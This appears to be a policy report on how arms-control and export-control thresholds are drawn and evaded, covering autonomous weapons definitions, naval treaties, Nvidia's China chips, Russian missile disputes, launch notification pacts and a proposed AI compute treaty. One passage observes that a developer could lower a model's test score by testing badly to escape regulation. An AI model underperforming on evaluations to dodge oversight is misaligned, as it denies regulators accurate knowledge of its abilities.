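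The humanitarian objection is that such features often work less well in war than in tests. The Israeli M85 submunition had a self-destruct device and a claimed failure rate of about 1 per cent, but researchers who surveyed strike sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war estimated closer to 10 per cent. A sensor that recognises vehicles may also be unable to tell an army lorry from a bus.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that the five criteria limit the damage even when the technology performs worse than expected. An American M26 rocket carries 644 submunitions, so a failure rate of 10 per cent would leave about 64 of them unexploded. At the same rate, five SMArt 155 shells would leave one in total. The M85 was too light to qualify for the exemption. This reply is convincing for unexploded submunitions, but it does not address the danger to the passengers on the bus.

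The Convention is an awkward precedent for autonomous weapons because its exemption requires each submunition to find its own target, a function that many governments now want to restrict. A crew firing a SMArt 155 at a particular tank formation could probably treat the shell as semi-autonomous under the American directive, which counts homing munitions as semi-autonomous if tactics make it likely that only the intended targets are within the sensor's view.

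### The UN text and the dispute over exclusions

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. An expert group chaired by the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch spent three years working on elements of a possible agreement and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

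The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling Text* (December 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The draft covered such a system even if a person had set the parameters of its targets, and even if someone could use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.

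The characterisation is in paragraph 25 of the final report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained shortly before the group adopted the report that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation, which does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. The paragraph therefore has no equivalent of the INF Treaty's exemption for interceptors or the EU AI Act's exclusion of military systems.

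Paragraph 25 distinguishes weapons that attack a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A system that selects which objects to attack within a category remains covered. This resembles the American idea of a specific target group, but coverage depends on the system's capability rather than its owner's intention.

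In den Bosch did not name the states that had proposed exclusions based on purpose. Some governments had argued for narrow definitions in earlier years. Russia proposed in 2017 to cover only unmanned equipment "other than ordnance", which would have left out munitions that choose their own targets. China suggested in 2018 that a lethal autonomous weapon had five characteristics, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. This would have made the coverage narrow, because a weapon had to meet all five conditions, and one with a working off switch would have been excluded. The ban on cluster munitions also has five tests, but a weapon must pass them all to be exempt, which makes the exemption narrow.

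In September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that the rules that follow the characterisation should not restrict legitimate research and industry or preclude autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised. By contrast, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said in its working paper that paragraph 25 was a workable definition that states must not narrow. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

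States with such different aims could accept a broad characterisation partly because it had so few consequences. The Swiss delegate described the report's "two-tier approach", which prohibits some of the systems it covers and regulates others, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. Negotiators may fight much harder for exclusions if the same words become part of a binding treaty.

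The main dispute at the CCW's Review Conference in November was whether that will happen. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and around 100 countries supported binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of some formal sessions.

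Early on 21 November the conference reached a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. This mandate goes beyond further discussion, but any party can still block a treaty in 2028.

InfoCom adds that some observers want states to prepare for a process outside the CCW. Supporters of a cluster munitions ban took that route after CCW member states failed to agree on one. They got a treaty with a strict exemption, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

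### Four weapons under both definitions

The table applies the American directive and the UN characterisation to four weapons.

| Weapon | American directive | UN characterisation |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun on a crewed warship | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Covered |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars | Autonomous, needs senior review | Covered |
| Sea mine that reacts to a ship's noise and magnetic field | Outside the directive | Probably covered |
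| Drone that loses its link but follows the target its operator chose | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Probably not covered, if it cannot choose another target |

The US Navy's Phalanx gun uses radar to find incoming missiles and, in automatic mode, fires unless the crew stops it. The directive exempts it from senior review because it defends a crewed ship against materiel, but the navy would need that review to have it fire automatically at people. It is unclear whether the exemption covers firing at small crewed boats, since a boat is materiel but its crew is not. The gun's defensive purpose makes no difference under the UN characterisation, so a state that wants to keep such guns has to negotiate either requirements the guns can meet or a separate exemption.

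A loitering munition circles until it finds or receives a target and then dives into it. The Harpy chooses which radar to attack, but earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 pursued a target that the operator had selected. Anduril's Altius drone is harder to classify. Just Security reports that it can carry out an entire mission by itself, but that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided on each attack. The directive would probably treat the Altius as semi-autonomous if the military intended to use it only that way, while the UN characterisation would cover it because of what it can do.

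Even a target group chosen by a person can become unclear. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its old position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Drones that search this area for the original tanks may in practice be choosing their own targets.

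A definition by function can be broad enough to cover some sea mines. A mine that compares a passing ship's noise and magnetic field with stored patterns arguably identifies, selects and engages a target, although an old contact mine, which explodes when a ship hits it, does not identify anything. The directive excludes "mines" but does not define the word. The American Captor mine of the Cold War waited on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. The exclusion might not apply to an underwater drone that did the same job from the same place with the same torpedo.

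The drone that loses its link shows why a time limit would be a poor substitute for these definitions. Suppose an operator selects a tank and jamming cuts the connection five seconds before impact. At 30 metres per second, the drone flies the last 150 metres alone. If it can only follow the selected tank, it is semi-autonomous, because the directive expressly allows weapons to home in on a target that an operator has selected. But if smoke hides the tank and the software picks another one nearby, the drone has selected its own target in the same five seconds. Under the directive, its classification would then depend on whether it was meant to do this, and under the UN characterisation only on whether it could. A drone that lost its link ten kilometres away and could attack only the tank its operator chose would still be semi-autonomous, even after flying alone for more than five minutes.

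## Building to the limit and disputes over who has crossed it

When a rule sets a threshold, some designers stay just below it, some put their effort into an exempt class, and a few cross it in secret. Only the secret crossing is a violation, though critics often call all three cheating. In the scope formula, a design just inside the limit has *m*(*x*) slightly below *T*, an exempt design belongs to *E*, and a violator owns something that the rule covers but ignores the duty. Inspectors can catch violators, but only the rule's drafters can respond if lawful designs defeat its purpose.

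### Treaty cruisers and torpedo boats

The naval treaties between the world wars led to all three kinds of behaviour. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It did not limit the number of cruisers, but no cruiser could displace more than 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches. Britain already had cruisers of nearly 9,800 tons and wanted to keep them, although most cruisers were much smaller. Under the treaty, a navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser risked meeting one over 40 per cent larger. All five signatories soon began building close to the maximum.

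The treaty's counting rule was "standard displacement", which included crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel. Designers therefore saved weight on hulls and armour and could add fuel freely. Britain's Kent class came out just under the 10,000-ton limit, and the American *Pensacola* was about 900 tons below it because its designers had overestimated the weight. Italy's four Zara-class cruisers exceeded the limit, displacing about 11,500 tons while Italy declared 10,000. An extra 15 per cent is hard to see from a distance, but in 1936 an explosion forced one of them, the *Gorizia*, into dock at Gibraltar, where British officers could estimate its true displacement.

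The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added separate tonnage limits for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches and for those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan had nearly used up its allowance for the larger guns, so it built four Mogami-class cruisers, each with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches. The designers made sure the ships could later take 8-inch guns, which the navy installed after the treaty expired. The 6.1-inch guns complied with the treaty, but the ships were well above their declared 8,500 tons.

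Japan also used the exemption for small warships. Its Chidori-class torpedo boats had a design displacement of 535 tons, below the 600-ton limit, so they did not count towards Japan's destroyer tonnage. They carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, while a large Japanese destroyer of the time carried six such guns on about three times the displacement. The weight of these weapons high on a small hull made the boats unstable. In March 1934 one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm and about 100 men died. The navy rebuilt the class with fewer weapons and completed only four of the twenty boats it had planned.

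### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it.

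Within weeks Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same processing score and a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later cut the connection speed of its stronger H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold that version as the H800. Slower connections delay training when thousands of chips work on one model, but the loss can be small. If a group of H100s spent 10 per cent of a training run exchanging data, and could not compute while doing so, the slower connection would make the exchange take 2.25 times as long and the whole run 12.5 per cent longer. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

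The Commerce Department rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the test for connections, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to cover a data-centre chip. It also added "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Under the new rule, weaker data-centre chips needed at least advance notice to the government if they had either:

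- a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it met neither pair of conditions. But its memory was faster than the H100's. Running a trained language model requires repeatedly reading its parameters from memory, so fast memory can matter more than processing speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for using them to answer users' questions, and reasoning models made this second use more valuable. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, then reversed its position three months later.

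The 2023 rule exempted a chip that scored below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. It allowed exports of higher-scoring consumer chips after advance notice. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scored about 5,285. Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China, with 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a score of about 4,700. Gamers lost little performance, but the exemption depended on the use the maker intended, and buyers could use the cards differently. Some Chinese workshops rebuilt gaming cards for servers.

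In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on exports of AI chips to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) gives the new thresholds as a score below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips below both still need a licence, but officials now consider each application on its merits. Previously they presumed they would refuse, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China*.

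This time the government seems to have fitted the thresholds to existing chips. It cited Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data-centre company Introl, gives the MI325X a processing score of 20,800, only 1 per cent below the threshold, and the H200 a score of 15,832. The H200's score is nearly seven times that of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the previous rule.

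The policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States on 15 January 2026, and it caps exports to China at a share of American sales. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* concludes that this effectively rules out China-only models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. Chips made abroad would then presumably be subject to a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the country, as The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) explains. The November 2026 rule on remote computing dealt with a different workaround, in which companies rent chips abroad that they cannot import.

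### South Korea's cruise missiles

In 1979 South Korea agreed to limit the range of its ballistic missiles to 180 kilometres in return for American missile technology. In 2001 the two governments raised the limit to 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms, the same figures as in the Missile Technology Control Regime. The range limit did not apply to cruise missiles, and South Korea went on to develop the Hyunmoo-3, a cruise missile with a range of up to 1,500 kilometres.

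South Korea broke no promise by doing this, because the United States had agreed to the distinction between ballistic and cruise missiles. The distinction rested on a real difference in speed. A ballistic missile covers 300 kilometres in about five minutes, while a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes twenty. A cruise missile can destroy a fixed radar site, but a mobile launcher may have left before it arrives.

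South Korea kept asking for longer ballistic ranges, which suggests that its cruise missiles were only a partial substitute. In 2012 it sought 1,000 kilometres and the United States agreed to 800. The two governments dropped the payload limit in 2017 and abolished the guidelines in 2021.

### The Russian 9M729 missile

The best-known dispute over a missile threshold concerned the INF Treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a longer range. Russia denied it, and the two sides still disagreed about the facts when the treaty ended five years later.

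The treaty let a state test cruise missiles for ships and aircraft on land, from a fixed launcher that it used only for tests. Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, explained in November 2018 how Russia had allegedly exploited this exemption with a missile called the 9M729:

| Launcher | Distance flown | Lawful if the missile was |
|---|---|---|
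| Fixed | Well over 500 km | Intended for ships or aircraft |
| Mobile | Under 500 km | Unable to fly 500 km |

Either flight could have been lawful by itself, so the dispute depended on whether both used the same missile. If they did, Russia had a missile that could fly more than 500 kilometres and take off from a vehicle, which the treaty banned. According to the Congressional Research Service, the tests began in 2008, but the United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, explained that American analysts had learned only gradually that the missile was ground-launched.

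Russia acknowledged the 9M729 only after the United States published its name in late 2017. It then said the missile could not fly far enough to violate the treaty. According to TASS, a Russian general told a briefing in Moscow in January 2019 that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. He said this was 10 kilometres less than the range of an older missile, the 9M728, because a new warhead and control system had made the 9M729 heavier. He cited a 2017 exercise as confirmation.

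A flight of 480 kilometres could not show whether the 9M729's range exceeded the 500-kilometre limit, because the missile might have landed with fuel to spare. Russia also displayed the missile's container and a diagram comparing it with an older missile. The analyst Pavel Podvig noted in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2019) that the diagram gave the two missiles virtually identical engines and fuel tanks, with the 9M729 only 0.53 metres longer. If the diagram was accurate, the missiles should have had similar ranges. But similar ranges would not show that both were below 500 kilometres, since some analysts thought the older missile could fly several times farther than it had in tests.

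Podvig had earlier suggested a less serious explanation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*, he thought Russia might have tested a long-range naval missile from a mobile launcher, which would have broken the rule on test launchers without giving Russia a new ground-launched weapon. American officials denied that the violation was a technicality, and by late 2018 they had reported that Russia had deployed several battalions of the disputed missile.

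The United States demanded that Russia scrap the missile or its launcher, or verifiably reduce the missile's range, according to Reuters' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018). Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States did something similar for its launchers in Romania. The United States refused and withdrew from the treaty.

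Evidence from the war in Ukraine now supports the American charge. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cited a Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 missile 23 times since August 2025. Ukrainian prosecutors later told Reuters that one launched on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, according to The Jerusalem Post. Ukraine is a party to the war, and Russia could have modified the missile after the treaty ended. But if the figure is right, the missile flew two and a half times as far as Russia had said it could, and it seems more likely that Russia's 2019 claim was false than that Russia later extended the range that much.

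### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. Each raised a real question about the treaty's definitions, though none answered the charge about the 9M729.

Russia objected to the rockets that the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests. One of these, the Hera, used stages from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. Whether these rockets broke the INF Treaty depended on two provisions. The treaty covered only missiles that a state had tested or deployed as weapons, and the Hera had never carried a warhead. It also allowed booster rockets for research under conditions that Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) lists from an American fact sheet. The stages had to be of types that existed in June 1988 and had not belonged to a banned missile.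 Each country could have at most 35 launchers for such rockets, all fixed, above ground and at declared sites.

On this point the American case was strong. Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014), by the former Senate staff member Thomas Moore, adds that Russia had accepted five missile silos converted for target launches when it negotiated New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons. Still, a country that flies an unarmed rocket 1,000 kilometres learns how to build a missile with that range, and the conditions could only limit how much it learned.

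The charge about armed drones was harder to answer from the text. The treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and covered it if it was a "weapon-delivery vehicle". An armed American Reaper seems to meet this definition. The United States replied that a missile flies one way, whereas a drone returns to base. The definition did not mention reuse, so this reply depended on an unwritten exemption, although it matched how most people use the word "missile", and the negotiators of 1987 were hardly thinking of aircraft like the Reaper.

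The Congressional Research Service also suggested that a remotely piloted drone might not count as "unmanned". This argument is weaker, because the pilot is not on board. Moore saw no evidence that any American drone was a weapon-delivery vehicle in the treaty's sense, but the United States had been firing missiles from Predators in combat since 2001. Russia was developing armed drones too, so it had little reason to want its own reading of the treaty enforced.

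Russia's remaining charge concerned Aegis Ashore, the American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. They use a launcher related to the Mk 41, which fires both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles from American ships. The treaty exempted the interceptors, but the launcher's status depended on the type rule, under which a single test with a banned missile would have banned every launcher of that type. The United States had fired Tomahawks from Mk 41s only at sea, where the treaty allowed them. It also said that the launcher on land was a different type, which lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk.

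An observer could not see that difference from outside. START and SALT II had sometimes required visible differences between similar systems, but the INF Treaty did not require them here. The American reading of the text was better, but Russia reasonably worried that only software might be keeping a banned weapon out of the launcher.

Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States launched a crude missile that would certainly have violated it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The missile was a version of the Tomahawk, fired from a Mk 41 on land. The launch confirmed that a land-based Mk 41 could fire an offensive missile, but not that the launchers in Romania could have done so without changes. In 2020 President Putin proposed inspections to check that the American sites could not fire offensive missiles and that Russia had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, according to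 the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

### A missile tested just above the upper limit

Russia's RS-26 ballistic missile raised the opposite problem, because a longer test could take it past the INF Treaty's upper limit of 5,500 kilometres and so outside the ban. After a failed launch in 2011, Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012, only 300 over the limit. It then tested the missile twice to a range of 2,050 kilometres, in October 2012 and June 2013.

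Under the treaty's definition, one successful long flight was enough to make the RS-26 an intercontinental missile. American senators had foreseen this in 1988, when the chief negotiator, Maynard Glitman, told them that a missile tested even once beyond 5,500 kilometres would fall outside the treaty. The State Department later added an exception for a missile whose long test used a different configuration, such as fewer warheads, but it did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed.

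This exception could have mattered because the RS-26 reportedly carried a single warhead on its long flight and a "new combat payload" in the June 2013 test. Russia may also have had an innocent reason for the short flights, which was to see whether the missile could evade missile defences. The flights ended at Sary-Shagan, where Russia has radars for testing such defences. The United States never declared the RS-26 a violation. In 2013 Brookings' *Allegations of Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Violations* found no basis for the charges reported in the press at the time.

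The long test classed the missile as intercontinental, so it would count towards a cap under New START. Russia avoided a ban on the missile but had to fit it within that cap, which was worthwhile only if it wanted a missile for intermediate-range targets badly enough to give up another long-range one. That motive became more plausible in November 2024, when Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, which Putin called an intermediate-range missile and the Pentagon said was based on the RS-26.

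### What predicts evasion

These cases suggest that a builder compares the cost of the rule with the cost of avoiding it. Let *D* be what the builder loses if the rule covers its product, *L* the value of the performance it gives up to stay outside, and *R* the cost of the redesign. Building to the limit pays if:

*L* + *R* < *D*

For Nvidia, *D* was most of a market that had provided at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia could keep much of that market by slowing an existing connection on the chip, so *L* and *R* were both small.

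A state or company is more likely to risk violating a limit when exceeding it brings a large gain. Italy could fit much thicker armour on a cruiser by exceeding the weight limit by 15 per cent. A Russian missile with a range of 480 kilometres can reach Poland from Kaliningrad, but one with a range of 2,000 kilometres can reach Germany from mainland Russia. A seller gains little from a gaming card with slightly more cores, so it can stay below the threshold.

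The choice of measured property also matters, because some properties are much easier to change than others. Nvidia could alter a chip's connection speed within weeks, whereas a navy that wanted a lighter cruiser had to give up armour, guns or speed. A missile's range is even easier to change when it is defined by tests, since the owner can choose a different target. The rule for the RS-26 was therefore easier to evade than a rule based on the missile's size would have been.

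Builders move into an exempt class if it can do the same job. South Korea built cruise missiles because they could do part of the work of longer-range ballistic missiles. The London Naval Treaty exempted slow ships of up to 2,000 tons, and the United States built two gunboats, *Erie* and *Charleston*, almost exactly to the exemption's limits, with four 6-inch guns and a speed of 20 knots. They were too slow to accompany a fleet, and it built no more. A good substitute can also reduce violations, because a builder with a lawful alternative has less to gain from breaking the rule. But Russia already had such an alternative in its long-range naval cruise missiles, and Coats thought it wanted the 9M729 partly because ground-launched missiles were cheap and hard to destroy.

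Well-known disputes are a biased sample, since few people write about the many designers whom a threshold did not affect. Comparing these disputes is therefore more useful for finding where a rule is weak than for predicting how often people will evade it.

An AI developer can stay just below a threshold on training compute with little loss of capability. Suppose a developer planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cut this to 9.9 × 10²⁴ to avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk. If the scaling pattern from 2020 held, the model's prediction error would rise by only about 0.5 per cent. If complying is expensive, regulators should expect a cluster of models just under the threshold. These models would be almost as capable as those just above it, but the cluster would not be evidence of violations.

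A developer that wants a much stronger model has more reason to change how its compute is counted, for instance by using distillation or moving work to a stage the rule leaves out. If the threshold is based on tests, a developer can lower its model's score by testing badly. Exemptions for AI may also be easier to exploit than those for ships. A gunboat limited to 20 knots could not do a cruiser's job, but a model exempted because its developer is small or uses it only for research can have the same abilities as a covered one.

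## Notification and prohibition in launch agreements and proposed AI treaties

A developer has little reason to stay just below a threshold if crossing it only means sending a report. The type of duty also affects where drafters should set the threshold, because covering a harmless system does far more harm under a ban than under a duty to report. Governments have often accepted broad duties to report missile launches, including harmless ones. The best-known draft AI treaties attach much heavier duties to their thresholds.

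### The cost of a false alarm

The argument for matching the threshold to the duty starts from the premise that systems with higher measured values are more likely to be dangerous. Otherwise no threshold would help. The next premise is that covering a harmless system has a cost, *c*, while covering a dangerous one has a benefit, *b*, which is the harm that the duty prevents. If a share *p* of the systems at a given level is dangerous, it is worth covering that level when:

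*p* × *b* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Since *p* rises with the measured value, the threshold should be the value at which *p* reaches *c* / (*b* + *c*). A duty with a smaller *c* therefore allows a lower threshold, as long as *b* stays the same.

But *b* also falls, because a report prevents less harm than a ban. The argument therefore holds only if the cost falls by a larger factor than the benefit. Suppose a ban costs the developer of a harmless system 50 million dollars and prevents a billion dollars of damage when the system is dangerous. The ban is then worthwhile if at least one system in 21 is dangerous. If a report costs 10,000 dollars and prevents 20 million dollars of damage on average, because officials sometimes act on it, it is worthwhile even if only one system in about 2,000 is dangerous.

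A low reporting threshold makes sense only if somebody uses the reports. If officials rarely read them, the benefit might fall to 100,000 dollars, and reporting would be worthwhile only where at least one system in 11 is dangerous. The reporting threshold should then be higher than the threshold for the ban.

In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought that a research rocket launched from Norway might be an American missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal* (Bleek, 2001) says that President Boris Yeltsin reportedly activated his nuclear briefcase and stood down only after the operators determined that the rocket would not hit Russia.

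Russia needed to know about the rocket launch even though it was harmless, because launch notices are meant to stop one side from mistaking a harmless launch for an attack. Reports of harmless AI training runs serve this purpose only if a rival is watching the data centre and might draw the wrong conclusion.

### Six agreements on missile launches

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 created the first American and Soviet duty to announce launches, but only those that would leave a country's own territory in the direction of the other side. SALT II would have extended the duty to multiple launches of intercontinental missiles, but it added no such duty for missiles launched from submarines.

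Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) reproduces the text that closed these gaps. From 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The notice had to include the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. It was valid for four days, and neither side had to report a cancellation or delay within that time.

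START I extended this duty in 1991. Its *Protocol on Notifications*, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, also required the parties to announce test flights of prototypes and flights in which a long-range missile carried something into the upper atmosphere or space. They had to state which radio frequencies the missile would use to send back flight data and whether they would encrypt the data. START left silos used for space launches out of its count of deployed silo launchers, but still required notice when a long-range missile flew to space.

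The US–Russian memorandum of December 2000 lowered the threshold much further. According to Bleek, it required notice of ballistic missile launches with a range or maximum altitude above 500 kilometres, less than a tenth of the range at which START classed a land-based missile as intercontinental. The parties could exempt launches in combat. Notice of space launches was the norm, but the memorandum allowed exceptions, for example for national security. It also provided for voluntary notice of experiments that could disturb early-warning radars.

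The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 has no range threshold. Subscribing states agreed to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, according to the copy of the text in SIPRI's *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002). Their notices should include the rocket's general class, the launch area, the planned direction and the launch period. The Code does not specify how far in advance states must give notice. The Arms Control Association notes that it is not legally binding and has no formal penalties.

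India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce tests of all surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, whatever their range. This broad coverage suits two neighbours whose cities are within reach of fairly short-range missiles. The *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires at least three days' notice before a five-day launch period begins. It also prohibits both sides from testing from a site within 40 kilometres of the border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, or aiming at an area within 75 kilometres of either.

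The India-Pakistan missile notification agreement covers neither cruise missiles nor surface-to-air missiles. A Pakistani embassy official told Arms Control Today (*India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact*) that these limits reflected both sides' reservations. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile less than two months before the signing, and India tested two surface-to-air missiles on the day of the signing. In March 2022, an Indian missile landed in Pakistan by accident. According to the Deccan Herald, a Pakistani official thought it was possibly a BrahMos cruise missile, a type the agreement does not cover. Even if the agreement had covered it, a duty to announce tests could not have prevented an accidental launch.

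Russia and China returned to a rule based on direction in 2009. They notify each other of ballistic missile launches only if the range exceeds 2,000 kilometres and the missile flies towards the other country, according to Interfax's *Medvedev signs into law bill ratifying Russian-Chinese agreement on missile launch notification*. For Russia, this means flights to the east, north-east, south-east and south. The agreement also covers space launches in any direction.

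| Agreement | Ballistic missile launches covered | Notice | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1988 | All intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles | At least 24 hours | Shorter-range land-based missiles |
| START I, 1991 | The same, including prototypes and missiles used for space launch | At least 24 hours | Shorter-range land-based missiles |
| US–Russian memorandum, 2000 | Range or altitude above 500 km | Before and after launch | Combat launches, some space launches |
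| Hague Code, 2002 | No range threshold | Before launch, no fixed period | Cruise missiles |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | All surface-to-surface tests | At least three days | Cruise and surface-to-air missiles |
| Russia–China, 2009 | Above 2,000 km, towards the other party | Before and after launch | Launches in other directions |

The 1988 agreement has no end date, and either side can leave it with a year's notice. START I's notification requirement ended when that treaty expired in December 2009. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024, Russia warned the United States about 30 minutes before it fired the Oreshnik at Dnipro, although the Kremlin said Russia had no duty to do so for an intermediate-range missile.

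Under the 2000 memorandum, notices were to pass through a joint centre in Moscow, with a system designed for 200 users so that other countries could join, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000). The centre never opened, and the memorandum appears never to have worked as planned.

The Hague Code is still in force, but states have followed it unevenly. Russia stopped sending notices in 2008 and complained that the United States and others were not sending theirs. The Moscow Times reported that the United States promised in May 2010 to send notices for commercial and NASA space launches and for "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, but did not make clear which ones it would leave out.

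The two Asian agreements also remain in force, as far as is publicly known. The India-Pakistan agreement renews automatically every five years unless either country decides otherwise. Russia and China signed a ten-year extension of theirs in December 2020, the day before it would have expired, according to China's State Council (2020). Notices under both agreements are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the parties send every required notice.

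### What a notice gives away

That confidentiality responds to the objection to low reporting thresholds that every report also discloses something. If what it discloses is valuable to a rival, *c* is much larger than the paperwork alone would make it.

The launch agreements deal with this mostly by keeping the notices vague. A submarine's safety depends on nobody knowing where it is, so under the 1988 agreement a notice only has to name the sea or the quarter of an ocean the missile will be launched from. A quarter of the Pacific is about 40 million square kilometres. The notifying country also chooses how large an impact area to declare. India and Pakistan's form is vaguer still. It gives the dates of the launch period and states that the test respects the distance limits, but it names neither the missile nor the launch site. Separate warnings to aircraft and ships show which areas to avoid.

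A missile launch is also hard to hide, because American and Russian satellites can detect a large rocket within minutes. Advance notice mostly gives the timing of a launch the other side would see anyway. The objection is stronger for the flight data that START covered, but the parties wanted that disclosure because they needed the data to check each other's missiles.

The objection is stronger for AI, because an outsider cannot see what a data centre is training. A notice could still be vague, stating only that a company will start a run of between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP within the next month. A rival would learn that a large model was coming but nothing about how to build one. However, a regulator would learn equally little about whether the model was dangerous. If the regulator asked for the code and data instead, the report would be more useful but also much more worth stealing.

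### The draft treaty with a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, published a draft treaty that asks for exactly this kind of information. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building a system far more intelligent than people until it is safe to do so. They define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft relies on training compute:

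- Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP is forbidden.
- Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP is forbidden, and this includes all training of models that predate the agreement.
- Any other training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval.
- Smaller runs need neither a report nor approval.

For runs that need approval, the developer must submit its training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The draft sets up a licensing regime, with no range of training compute in which a developer only has to report.

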